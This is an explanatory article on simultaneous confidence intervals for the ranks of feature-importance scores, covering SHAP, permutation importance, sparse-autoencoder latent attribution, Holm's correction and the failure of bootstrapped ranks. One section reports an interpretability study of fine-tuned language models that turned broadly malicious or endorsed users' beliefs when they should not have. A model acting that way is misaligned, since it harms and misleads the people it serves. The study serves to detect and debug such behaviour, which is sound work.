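# Simultaneous confidence intervals for ranks: how far can an audit trust a list of a model's most important features?

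## Why ask how certain a ranking of important features is?

An attribution method gives each feature of a machine-learning model a score for its contribution to the model's output or error. A feature can be an input variable, such as income in a lending model, or an internal unit, such as one of the directions into which researchers split a language model's internal activity. People who audit models usually rank the features and look at the top ones rather than use the full list of scores. The standard bar chart in the most common attribution software shows only ten features.

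Auditors compute the scores from a finite set of observations. Another set would give slightly different scores, which may change the order of features whose scores are close. Simultaneous confidence intervals for ranks measure this uncertainty by giving each feature a range of ranks, such as third to fifth. The probability that every range contains its feature's true rank is fixed in advance, commonly at 90% or 95%. Statisticians had already used such intervals to rank institutions when *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) adapted them to feature importance.

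### Three attribution methods

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, explains one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction and brings in the features' values one by one until it arrives at the actual prediction. Each feature gets credit for the change that it causes. Because that change depends on which features came before, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

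$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here p is the number of features, S runs over every group of features without j, and v(S) is the expected prediction given the values of the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the p features in which the features before j are exactly those in S.

A credit-scoring model might have two inputs, income and debts, and an average prediction of 100 points. For one applicant, income alone moves the expected score to 130, debts alone move it to 90, and both together give 110. Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 25. Debts subtract 10 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their SHAP value is −15. The two values sum to 10, the gap between this applicant's score and the average prediction.

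To describe the model as a whole, analysts average the absolute SHAP values over n observations:

$$\hat\Phi_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|$$

Without the absolute values, a feature that pushes some predictions up and others down could average out to zero. The result depends on the population as well as the model. Lundberg and Lee note that, for a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. An input with a large weight therefore scores zero if everyone in the data has the same value for it.

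Permutation importance, which goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001, looks at the model's errors. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each observation receives some other observation's value for that feature, and records how far the model's loss (a measure of its error) rises. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio: a value of 2 means that the loss doubles when the feature turns to noise, and a value of 1 means that it does not change. Neuhof and Benjamini take the difference, with B shuffles of feature j for each observation:

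$$\hat\Phi_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}L\bigl(f(x_i^{(j,b)}),y_i\bigr)-L\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For a fixed model and dataset, ranking the features by the ratio or by the difference gives the same order, because the unshuffled loss is the same for every feature.

Ranking features inside a language model requires a method that scores internal units. At each token (a word or a piece of one), a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites those activations as a combination of a few components from a very large dictionary. These components are called SAE latents, and each has its own direction in the space of activations. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) treat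 a latent as a cause of a completion (the text that the model produces after a prompt) if removing the latent's activity would make that completion less probable.

The direct way to measure this is to set the latent's activity back to its average over many prompts, run the model again and see how far the loss on the completion rises. That takes a separate run for every latent. Latent attribution replaces the rerun with a slope times a distance:

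$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

In this formula, d_i is the direction of latent i, a_t is the activations at token t, and ā is the baseline, the average activation over a large range of prompts. The gradient g_t is the rate at which the loss changes as the activations change. The first factor is therefore the slope of the loss along the latent's direction, and the second is the difference between the latent's activity and its baseline. The minus sign is there because the imagined change is from the actual activity back to the baseline. One gradient computation is enough for all latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the approximation holds only where the slope is roughly constant between the actual activity and the baseline. A high score requires both a steep slope and unusual activity, so a latent that could have promoted the completion but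 was at its usual level scores zero.

All these scores are averages, and Neuhof and Benjamini build their base-to-global framework on that fact. A feature's base score comes from one observation, one prompt or one run, and its global score is the average of its base scores over the sample. Its true score is the value its global score would take with unlimited data, for a fixed model and a fixed attribution method. Its true rank is its place when the features are ordered by true score, with rank 1 for the most important.

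The analyst has to decide what each row represents. With permutation importance, a row could be one observation or one reshuffling of the whole dataset, and the choice determines which kind of random variation the later statistics can measure. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the spread of the global scores hardly changed with the number of shuffles but shrank as the number of observations grew, which is a reason to use observations as rows.

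Researchers who study the insides of language models have begun to define their scores in the same way. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define a latent's attribution as an expected value over prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the importance of a model component as a population mean that any dataset can only estimate. They found that in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the exact effect of a connection varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With a gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They add that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates with such results.

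### One model, two rankings

Neuhof and Benjamini show what this scatter does to a ranking with a public dataset of 10,886 bicycle-rental records from Washington, D.C. An XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, predicts demand from seven inputs. They drew 1,000 independent samples of 50 observations and ranked the inputs by mean absolute SHAP value in each. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%. The two orders differ in the places of Workingday (whether the date is a working day) and Month. One sample of 50 gave these scores:

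| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temp | 33.8 | 3 |
| Workingday | 29.0 | 4 |
| Month | 24.0 | 5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

Hour is almost three times as important as the next input, and another sample is very unlikely to move it from first place. Workingday and Month are five points apart, and their order reverses in about three samples out of ten. An auditor who draws only one sample can't see this from the ranking. If the audit reports the four most important inputs, chance determines which of these two is included.

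The model that Neuhof and Benjamini fitted to these data accounted for 94% of the variation in demand on held-out records, so a poor model does not explain the uncertainty in the ranking. More data would help, but slowly. The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so if the gap between two features' true scores is half as large, telling them apart takes about four times as many observations.

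The attribution algorithm can also introduce chance, because many SHAP programs estimate the sum over groups of features by sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that, for individual predictions of a neural network on a credit dataset, two repeated runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons with one sampling method and in 32.0% with another.

### A ranking in a safety investigation

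An auditor can inspect every score when a model has only seven inputs. A large language model has millions of candidate features inside it, so auditors use the ranking to choose which ones to examine. OpenAI faced this constraint in its latent-attribution study of December 2025.

Its background is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had looked for the latents behind this by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen and kept 1,000. They then tested these by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations and grading the resulting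 answers. They ended with the ten latents that most strongly controlled the misalignment.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted to remove two limitations of that procedure. The latents whose activity changes most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so the first step may discard the relevant ones before anyone tests them. The procedure also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

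Their alternative computes attributions in a single model. They chose prompts that sometimes led to a bad completion and sometimes to a good one, sampled one of each, computed every latent's attribution for both and subtracted. Because the two completions share a prompt, the latents' activity on that prompt is the same for both, and the difference comes from the gradients. The difference is largest for the latents that most raise the probability of the bad completion relative to the good one. In the base-to-global framework, the difference for one pair is a base score, and the average over pairs is the global score.

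The first case was a model that had learned from fine-tuning to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The two researchers collected 35 pairs of completions and selected the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference from a dictionary that typically holds 2 million. Many of these had an obvious connection to the behaviour. The words most aligned with the top latents included "outrage" for the first, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth. The second case was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For this model, the researchers used 148 pairs and again selected 100 latents.

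In a separate steering test, Dupre la Tour and Mossing pushed the misbehaving model away from each latent's direction to see whether the bad behaviour declined, and pushed a well-behaved model towards it to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the new completions. In both directions, the top 100 latents by attribution difference included more that could steer the models than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. Guo and colleagues have since found a similar advantage in four other pairings of a language model with an SAE. On new prompts, switching off latents chosen by attribution changed the output more, on average, than switching off latents chosen by correlation and other statistics of activation.

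The same latent came first in both of OpenAI's rankings. It also had the strongest effect of any candidate in the steering tests, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary text.

The post gives no interval for any of the ranks. This hardly matters for first place, because the same latent, out of some 2 million, ranked first on two separate sets of completions, and the steering test supplied evidence that does not depend on the ranking. Chance could affect the lower ranks more. Suppose the attribution differences varied between pairs about as much as the gradient-based scores in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation equal to the mean. An average over 35 pairs would then typically be off by about a sixth of the score, and latents just inside the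 top 100 could easily change places with latents just outside it.

Steering catches a latent that entered the top 100 by luck, because the test shows no effect, but a latent that missed the cut by luck is never tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found a larger version of this fault in the earlier procedure. Missing some latents does little harm to their own conclusions, because they used the ranking to choose candidates for testing, not as proof. An audit that presented the same list as its finding would have no second test to catch the list's errors.

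### Why error bars on the scores do not settle the order

Researchers usually show the uncertainty in an average with an error bar, often a 95% confidence interval. The 95%, called the confidence level, describes the procedure that produces the intervals. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that over a long run of valid applications, 95% of the intervals contain the true value on average. The confidence level is not the probability that one particular interval, already computed, contains the true value.

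Two features' confidence intervals can overlap even when the data support ranking one above the other. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists treating overlap as a tie among the common misreadings of confidence intervals. Suppose that two features score 30 and 24, each with a standard error (the typical error of the average) of 2. Their 95% intervals, 26.1 to 33.9 and 20.1 to 27.9, overlap. The order, however, depends on the difference, which is 6. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. This is less than 4, the sum of the two standard errors, because the two scores seldom err by their full amount in opposite directions. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 11.5 and excludes zero. In a real feature ranking the errors are rarely independent, since every observation supplies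 a base score for both features, and this dependence can make the difference more or less certain.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives a related warning about intervals that express uncertainty in the values stored at a decision tree's leaves, its final nodes. The upper end of one feature's interval and the lower end of another's may come from different sets of leaf values, which cannot both hold in the same tree. A fair comparison evaluates both features using the same set.

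A direct comparison of two features usually yields a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one in the data if the two true scores are equal and the test's other assumptions hold. In the example it is about 0.03. Analysts fix a cut-off α in advance, often 0.05, and declare a difference if the p-value is no larger than α. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the features have a 3% chance of being tied, because the calculation already assumes a tie. A large p-value does not establish a tie either, since the sample may be too small to reveal the difference.

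A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two features that are tied. That may be tolerable for one pair, but seven features form 21 pairs. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, consider 20 independent tests with no real effects. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 tests, it exceeds 99%. Comparisons among the same features are not independent, so the exact figures differ for a ranking, but the risk still grows with the number of pairs.

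A gap between two error bars is good evidence that two features differ in importance if the auditor picked that pair before seeing the data. An auditor who scans a chart for gaps is in effect comparing every pair, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false statement among all those tested. *RIPOSTE*, a framework for laboratory research, explains that if this rate is 5%, about five out of 100 repetitions of the entire set of tests would include a false positive. The simplest way to limit the rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a cut-off of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 for each. However, more real differences then go undetected. The false discovery rate, a more lenient standard, is the expected share of false statements among those made, and it allows some errors in a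 long list of findings.

Confidence intervals for ranks can likewise be marginal or simultaneous. A marginal interval's guarantee applies to one feature chosen in advance, say Month. It does not apply when an auditor looks at the results and reports on whichever feature came out on top, since that feature may have ranked first partly by chance. Simultaneous intervals cover all the features at once, so their guarantee still holds when the auditor chooses what to report after seeing the ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini construct them by comparing every pair of features, holding the familywise error rate of the comparisons at α, and counting for each feature how many others are demonstrably above or below it.

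## How is a simultaneous confidence interval for ranks built?

Ties complicate the definition of a true rank. Suppose that five features have true scores of 6, 4, 3, 3 and 1. The two features with a score of 3 share ranks 3 and 4, and neither belongs before the other. The range of ranks that tied features share is their rank-set. If Φ_j is the true score of feature j and p is the number of features, the rank-set runs from l_j to u_j:

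$$l_j=1+\#\{k:\Phi_k>\Phi_j\},\qquad u_j=p-\#\{k:\Phi_k<\Phi_j\}$$

Here # means "the number of", so a feature's best rank is 1 plus the number of features truly above it, and its worst rank is p minus the number truly below it. If a feature is not tied with any other, its best and worst ranks are equal and the rank-set is a single rank.

Some features tie exactly, because an input that a model never uses has an importance of zero. Neuhof and Benjamini trained a model with 118 inputs to decide whether two records describe the same place. Of these inputs, 31 scored zero, so they share ranks 88 to 118.

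An interval from L_j to U_j covers feature j if it contains the feature's whole rank-set. Analysts may give tied items the best of the shared ranks, the worst or something in between, as Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) explain in *csranks*. An interval that contains the whole rank-set is correct under all of these conventions.

With rank-sets, the marginal and simultaneous guarantees can be written exactly. Marginal coverage is

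$$P\bigl([l_j,u_j]\subseteq[L_j,U_j]\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for each } j$$

and simultaneous coverage is

$$P\bigl([l_j,u_j]\subseteq[L_j,U_j]\ \text{for every } j\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Simultaneous coverage can be much lower than marginal coverage. If seven marginal 90% intervals each fail in a different tenth of samples, all seven are correct in only 30% of samples.

### Test, correct, count

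The analyst starts from a table of base scores, with one row per observation and one column per feature. Neuhof and Benjamini's procedure needs nothing else, so an outside auditor can run it without access to the model.

The analyst then compares every pair of features. For features j and k, this means subtracting one column from the other, row by row, to get n differences with mean d̄ and standard deviation s. The test statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error:

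$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt n}$$

This is the paired t-test. It uses differences within rows to account for both scores coming from the same observations. Each pair of features gets two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of the first is that j's true score is no higher than k's, and rejecting it means declaring j above k. The second test swaps j and k. With p features there are p(p − 1) tests, or 20 for five features.

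The p-values need a correction that keeps the familywise error rate at or below α. Neuhof and Benjamini use Sture Holm's 1979 procedure. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, as in the Bonferroni correction. If it is no larger than α/m, the analyst rejects its hypothesis and compares the next p-value with a slightly larger cut-off, α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its cut-off and does not reject that hypothesis or any of the remaining ones.

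Holm's procedure rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni's, and it still controls the error rate. Suppose that m₀ of the m hypotheses are true. Before the first false rejection, the analyst can have rejected at most the m − m₀ false hypotheses. At least m₀ hypotheses therefore remain, so the cut-off is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most m₀ × α/m₀, which is α. This holds however the tests are related to one another.

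The last step is to count. Call k "proved above" j if the corrected tests put k above j. Then:

$$L_j=1+\#\{k:\ k\text{ proved above }j\},\qquad U_j=p-\#\{k:\ k\text{ proved below }j\}$$

These formulas follow the definition of the rank-set, but use statistically significant differences instead of true ones. If no difference is significant, every interval runs from 1 to p.

### Five features, ten pairs

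Suppose five features, A to E, have mean scores of 0.50, 0.43, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 over 100 observations. For simplicity, assume every paired difference has a standard error of 0.03. With α at 5%, Holm's first cut-off is 0.05/20.

| Pair | Gap | Gap in standard errors | One-sided p-value | Holm's cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C against D or E (six pairs) | 0.25 to 0.45 | 8.3 to 15 | below 0.0001 | 0.0025 to 0.0033 | A, B and C above D and E |
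| A–C | 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.0006 | 0.0036 | A above C |
| D–E | 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.0006 | 0.0038 | D above E |
| A–B | 0.07 | 2.3 | 0.011 | 0.0042 | undecided |
| B–C | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.16 | not reached | undecided |

The other ten tests look for the opposite order, such as E above A. Their p-values are all above 0.5, so they prove nothing, but they still count towards the 20. Counting the results gives the intervals:

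| Feature | Mean score | Proved above it | Proved below it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | none | C, D, E | [1, 2] |
| B | 0.43 | none | D, E | [1, 3] |
| C | 0.40 | A | D, E | [2, 3] |
| D | 0.15 | A, B, C | E | [4, 4] |
| E | 0.05 | A, B, C, D | none | [5, 5] |

The correction leaves open the possibility that B is the most important feature. Without it, the analyst would have compared the A–B p-value of 0.011 with 0.05 and declared A the most important.

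Part of this caution comes from covering the whole list. Suppose an auditor had chosen A before seeing the data and wanted to know only how low its true rank might be. That question takes four tests, one against each other feature. Three succeed easily, which leaves a cut-off of 0.05 for the comparison with B. That test also succeeds, so A ranks first with 95% confidence. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds for A alone.

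Neuhof and Benjamini's bicycle-rental data show the same pattern. Their 90% intervals from the earlier sample of 50 observations, converted here so that rank 1 is the most important, are: Hour [1, 1], Year [2, 2], Temp [3, 4], Workingday [3, 5], Month [4, 5], Weather [6, 6] and Day [7, 7]. Only two of the 21 pairs are undecided, Temp–Workingday and Workingday–Month. Workingday–Month is the pair whose order changed from sample to sample.

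### Why the intervals contain the true ranks

To prove this, suppose the interval for feature j misses part of its rank-set. Then its lower end is too high or its upper end is too low.

If L_j is greater than l_j, the tests have placed L_j − 1 features above j, but only l_j − 1 are truly above it, so at least one of those verdicts is false. Likewise, if U_j is less than u_j, the tests have placed more features below j than are truly below it, so again at least one verdict is false.

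An interval can therefore miss a feature's true rank only if the verdict on at least one pair is false. The correction keeps the probability of at least one false verdict at or below α, so all the intervals contain their true ranks simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α.

The counting step adds no assumptions, so the intervals can fail only if the pairwise tests do, and an analyst can replace those tests without changing the rest of the method. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) did this for opinion polls in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*. They ranked Australian political parties using a test for counts of choices that is valid at any sample size, and kept Holm's correction and the counting rule.

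### From Tukey to feature importance

The oldest ingredient is a method that the statistician John Tukey described in an unpublished manuscript of 1953. Tukey's honest significant difference test sets one threshold for all pairs. If y_i and y_j are two observed scores with independent, normally distributed errors and standard errors σ_i and σ_j, the analyst declares a difference when

$$\frac{|y_i-y_j|}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}>q$$

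The threshold q is calculated by assuming that all p true scores are equal. Chance would still produce some gaps between the estimated scores, and q is chosen so that the largest gap exceeds it with probability α. For five scores with equal standard errors and α at 5%, q is about 2.73, compared with 1.96 for a single comparison of two scores. If the scores of A to E had independent errors of equal size, a gap would have to be larger than 0.082 to show which score is higher, and Tukey's method would leave the same two pairs undecided as Holm's.

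*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) uses Tukey's test to build intervals for ranks by counting, for each institution, how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. Earlier researchers had also counted pairwise differences, but some didn't correct for the number of tests. In a later manuscript on ranks, Holm corrected only for the comparisons involving a single institution, which gives a marginal interval.

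Al Mohamad and colleagues applied their method to 61 Dutch hospitals that operate on abdominal aneurysms. When they ranked the hospitals by deaths within 30 days, the 90% intervals covered almost the whole range from 1 to 61. Intervals that wide could mean that the hospitals perform equally well or that there is too little data to tell them apart. The researchers then ranked the same hospitals by the type of surgery each hospital chose and found clear differences. They concluded that the hospitals differ little in mortality. The contrast makes this plausible, but deaths are rare and carry less information than choices of procedure, so small differences in mortality could still exist.

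*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general version from economics, which does not require normal or independent errors. It requires only a set of confidence intervals for the differences between scores that, at least in large samples, all contain the true differences simultaneously with the required probability. Each interval that lies entirely above or below zero gives the order of one pair, and the counting proceeds as before.

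They explain the method with five American commuting zones, ranked by a measure of upward mobility between generations:

| Zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | 95% simultaneous interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | [1, 1] |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | [2, 4] |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | [2, 4] |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | [2, 5] |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | [4, 5] |

Jordan's estimate is much less precise than the others, which also widens its neighbours' rank intervals. Albany's estimate is very precise and clearly below those of Gordon and Trenton, but its interval includes rank 4 because the data cannot separate Albany from Jordan. In a feature ranking, one feature with erratic base scores can likewise widen the intervals of features whose own scores are steady.

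Mogstad and colleagues also compared their method with one by Klein, Wright and Wieczorek, who build simultaneous intervals for the scores themselves and rank one item above another only if their intervals do not overlap. In simulations, the Klein method usually gave much wider rank intervals, because two scores can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap.

Neuhof and Benjamini based their method on the Tukey-based one, which assumes independent, normally distributed errors. Independence is reasonable for hospitals because they treat different patients. But each row of an attribution table contains a score for every feature, so the features' errors may be correlated, and the scores are often far from normally distributed. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore replaced Tukey's single threshold with a separate paired test for each pair of features, followed by Holm's correction or one based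 on resampling. In their simulations, this made almost no difference when the scores were uncorrelated and gave shorter intervals than the Tukey-based method when they were correlated.

The R package ICRanks implements the Tukey-based intervals, csranks implements those of Mogstad and colleagues, and Neuhof and Benjamini have published Python code for theirs.

### Why a wrong direction must count as an error

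Five features form ten pairs, so the analyst could run ten tests of equality instead of 20 tests. Whenever a test rejects equality, the analyst would declare the feature with the higher observed score to be above the other.

The familywise error rate of such tests counts only false claims that two features differ. Suppose that B's true score is slightly higher than A's, but in the sample A comes out well ahead. The analyst rejects equality and places A above B. The true scores do differ, so this doesn't count as an error, even though the order is wrong. The wrong order affects the intervals because the analyst adds one to the count of features above B instead of the count above A.

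A directional error, or type III error, is giving a real difference the wrong sign. Mogstad and colleagues require control of the mixed directional familywise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one mistake, either a directional error or declaring a difference where there is none. One-sided tests in both directions achieve this. If B is truly above A, the hypothesis that A is no higher than B is true, so declaring A above B is a false rejection and the familywise error rate includes it.

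The requirement matters most for step-down methods, which lower the threshold after each rejection. They are based on the idea that a correctly rejected hypothesis can cause no further error. This is true for tests of equality, but a procedure that correctly rejects equality may still get the sign of the difference wrong. Mogstad and colleagues cite Juliet Shaffer's 1980 result that a stepwise procedure does not, in general, control directional errors if it drops both one-sided hypotheses of a pair as soon as it rejects one of them.

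In the five-feature example, Holm's procedure over 20 tests has 12 hypotheses left after eight rejections, so the cut-off for A–B is 0.05/12, or 0.0042. If each rejection removed both hypotheses of the pair, only four would be left and the cut-off would be 0.0125. The A–B p-value of 0.011 would then pass, and A would be first. Neuhof and Benjamini think this less strict form of Holm's procedure would probably work well for approximately normal data, but they use the one-sided form. The one-sided form is safer for an audit because its guarantee does not depend on that expectation.

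The same problem rules out some refinements of Tukey's test. REGWQ, the best-known step-down version, tests whether whole blocks of items are equal and finds more differences than the original test. Al Mohamad and colleagues rejected it for ranking because nobody had proved that it protects against directional errors, although some authors believe it does.

In an earlier version of their paper, Al Mohamad and colleagues built a step-down variant that does have such a proof. After each round they recalculate the threshold from the pairs still undecided, but they keep the reverse hypothesis of every decided pair in the calculation. The gain was small. In a simulation with 50 items, the intervals separated 79.7% of pairs, up from 79.1%. In the hospital ranking by type of surgery, five intervals became shorter by one rank.

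### Why resampling the ranks fails

Many analysts use the bootstrap instead of the tests. They draw n rows from the table with replacement and rank the features again, thousands of times. For each feature, they then report the range that contains, say, the middle 95% of its ranks. Mogstad and colleagues note that the OECD has reported a "range of ranks" of this type for PISA, its international comparison of school students.

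The bootstrap works well for many averages, but it goes wrong for ranks when true scores are equal or nearly so. Scores from the new samples scatter around the observed scores, which already include the chance error of the original sample. Suppose 100 features have the same true score. The best possible rank of each is 1, so each interval must include 1. Chance spreads out the observed scores, and some feature lands in the middle of the list. To come first in a resample, it would have to overtake about 50 features, many of them well ahead. That almost never happens, so its bootstrap interval leaves out rank 1.

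Mogstad and colleagues prove that these intervals can fall short of their stated coverage whenever there are more than two items. If an item is tied with others, the coverage probability tends to zero as the number of items grows.

Simulations show that this problem can be severe even for lists of ordinary length. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested a 2014 method by Zhang and others, which widens bootstrap-type intervals with the aim of making them all hold at once. They used ten items, each measured with a standard error of 1, and set a target of 95% coverage. When the true scores all lay within 0.1 of each other, all ten intervals were correct in only 37 of 100 simulated samples. When the scores were spread over a range of 15, all ten were correct in 90 samples. The Tukey-based intervals were all correct in at least 99 samples in every setting. In the later version of the paper, the target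 was 90% and the true scores typically differed by less than the standard error. The Zhang method's coverage was then 47% with ten items, 3% with 30 and zero with 50.

The method is attractive because its intervals are short, but in these cases they are too short to contain the true ranks as often as they should. A simple bootstrap of the ranks also fell short of its stated coverage under some conditions in Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations.

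Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, found that drawing fewer than n rows in each resample overcomes the difficulties, but the analyst then has to choose how many to draw. Another method, by Xie, Singh and Zhang, replaces the sudden jump between ranks with a smooth curve, which requires choosing how smooth to make it.

Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, instead simulate the random noise behind the data many times and use it to find the orderings that are compatible with the observations. Their guarantee holds at any sample size, even when scores are very close. The method requires noise with a known distribution that the analyst can simulate. It also assumes that no two true scores are exactly equal, which excludes a model with several unused inputs, whose true scores would be tied.

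Resampling works when it is applied to the differences between scores, because an average difference changes smoothly as two true scores approach each other, whereas a rank changes abruptly. Mogstad and colleagues use the bootstrap to find thresholds for these differences.

### How cautious the intervals are

A 95% guarantee is a minimum, and the actual coverage is often higher. Al Mohamad and colleagues prove that the coverage of their Tukey-based intervals is exactly 1 − α when all the true scores are equal. Every rank-set then runs from 1 to p, so declaring any two scores different removes a rank from some interval, which then fails to cover its rank-set. The probability of a miss is therefore the probability of declaring at least one false difference, which Tukey's threshold sets at α.

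Coverage rises when the true scores differ, for two reasons. First, pairs with a large true gap are very unlikely to be ordered wrongly, yet the threshold is still set to guard against errors in them. Second, an interval can contain the true rank even if a pair is ordered wrongly. Suppose a feature is truly third, behind X and Y. If the tests correctly place X above it, fail to place Y above it and wrongly place Z above it, the number of features placed above it is still two, so the interval correctly starts at 3.

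The second effect can be large. Al Mohamad and colleagues studied how far the nominal level of Tukey's test could be raised if the analyst knew that there were no exact ties. In their simulations, the least favourable case was a set of scores that were distinct but almost equal. For ten items with equal standard errors, tests at a nominal level of 15.8% still gave 95% coverage of the ranks. For 100 items, the level could rise to 54.5%. Raising the level shortens the intervals, but it would be unsafe for most feature rankings, where unused inputs tie at zero.

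Holm's procedure is also conservative in itself, because its cut-offs allow for the worst possible dependence between the tests. Neuhof and Benjamini aimed for 90% coverage and found almost 100%, both for their own method and for the Tukey-based one. This happened with artificial score tables of 10, 30 and 50 features, and with SHAP values from models trained on simulated data.

Intervals can be short even when coverage is near 100%, because a sample large enough to separate every pair of features shrinks each interval to the single true rank. At moderate sample sizes, the intervals can be wide. In one of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, an XGBoost model had 50 inputs with no ties in their true scores. With 1,000 observations, the average interval spanned about a third of the ranking. Some of that width comes from true scores that are very close, and some from the method being conservative.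 Neuhof and Benjamini name narrower intervals as a goal for future work.

The caution does not protect against an inaccurate pairwise test. Neuhof and Benjamini found a clear failure in a simulation with 30 inputs and a random forest, where the SHAP values of some inputs had extremely long tails, with most values small and a few enormous. With Holm's correction, all the intervals were correct in 8% of samples of 100 observations and in 1% of samples of 3,000. The resampling-based correction did better, but its coverage also fell as the sample grew, from 63% to 14%.

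Neuhof and Benjamini traced the errors to inputs whose true scores were almost identical and whose averages depended on a few rare values. This may not be the full explanation, since a t-test normally becomes more accurate as the sample grows, and here more data made the errors worse. For such cases they recommend a robust test, which extreme values affect less. An auditor who follows this advice should check what the new test compares. If it discards the largest values before averaging, the intervals describe a ranking by trimmed averages, which may differ from the ranking by mean score in the audit's chart.

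## How does correlation between importance scores change the intervals?

The scores in an attribution table can depend on one another in two ways. Two features' columns can be correlated, because the same observations supply both, and rows can resemble one another, for example when several prompts share a template. (Correlation between a model's inputs, such as income and education, is a different problem, because it changes what the scores estimate.)

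Correlated columns can make the order of two features more or less certain. Related rows usually make it less certain, and a method that accounts for correlated columns may not account for related rows.

### The variance of a difference

Let e_j and e_k be the errors of two features' global scores. The error of the gap between the scores is e_j − e_k, and its square is e_j² + e_k² − 2e_je_k. Over many samples, the average of e_j² is the variance σ_j², the average of e_k² is σ_k², and the average of e_je_k is the covariance σ_jk. This gives

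$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Phi_j-\hat\Phi_k)=\sigma_j^2+\sigma_k^2-2\sigma_{jk}$$

If the errors in two scores tend to have the same sign, the covariance is positive and part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the errors tend to have opposite signs, the covariance is negative and the subtraction adds their sizes together. Dividing the covariance by σ_jσ_k gives the correlation ρ, which lies between −1 and 1. For two scores that each have a variance of 1, the variance of the difference is 2 − 2ρ.

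The table applies this to the earlier example of two features that score 30 and 24, each with a standard error of 2:

| Correlation | Variance of the difference if each score has variance 1 | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 to 7.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.5 to 11.5 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 3.46 | −0.8 to 12.8 |

An analyst who assumes independence gets the middle interval whatever the true correlation is. If the correlation is 0.9, the assumed variance is ten times too large, so the analyst needs ten times as many observations to detect a given gap but does not make extra false claims.

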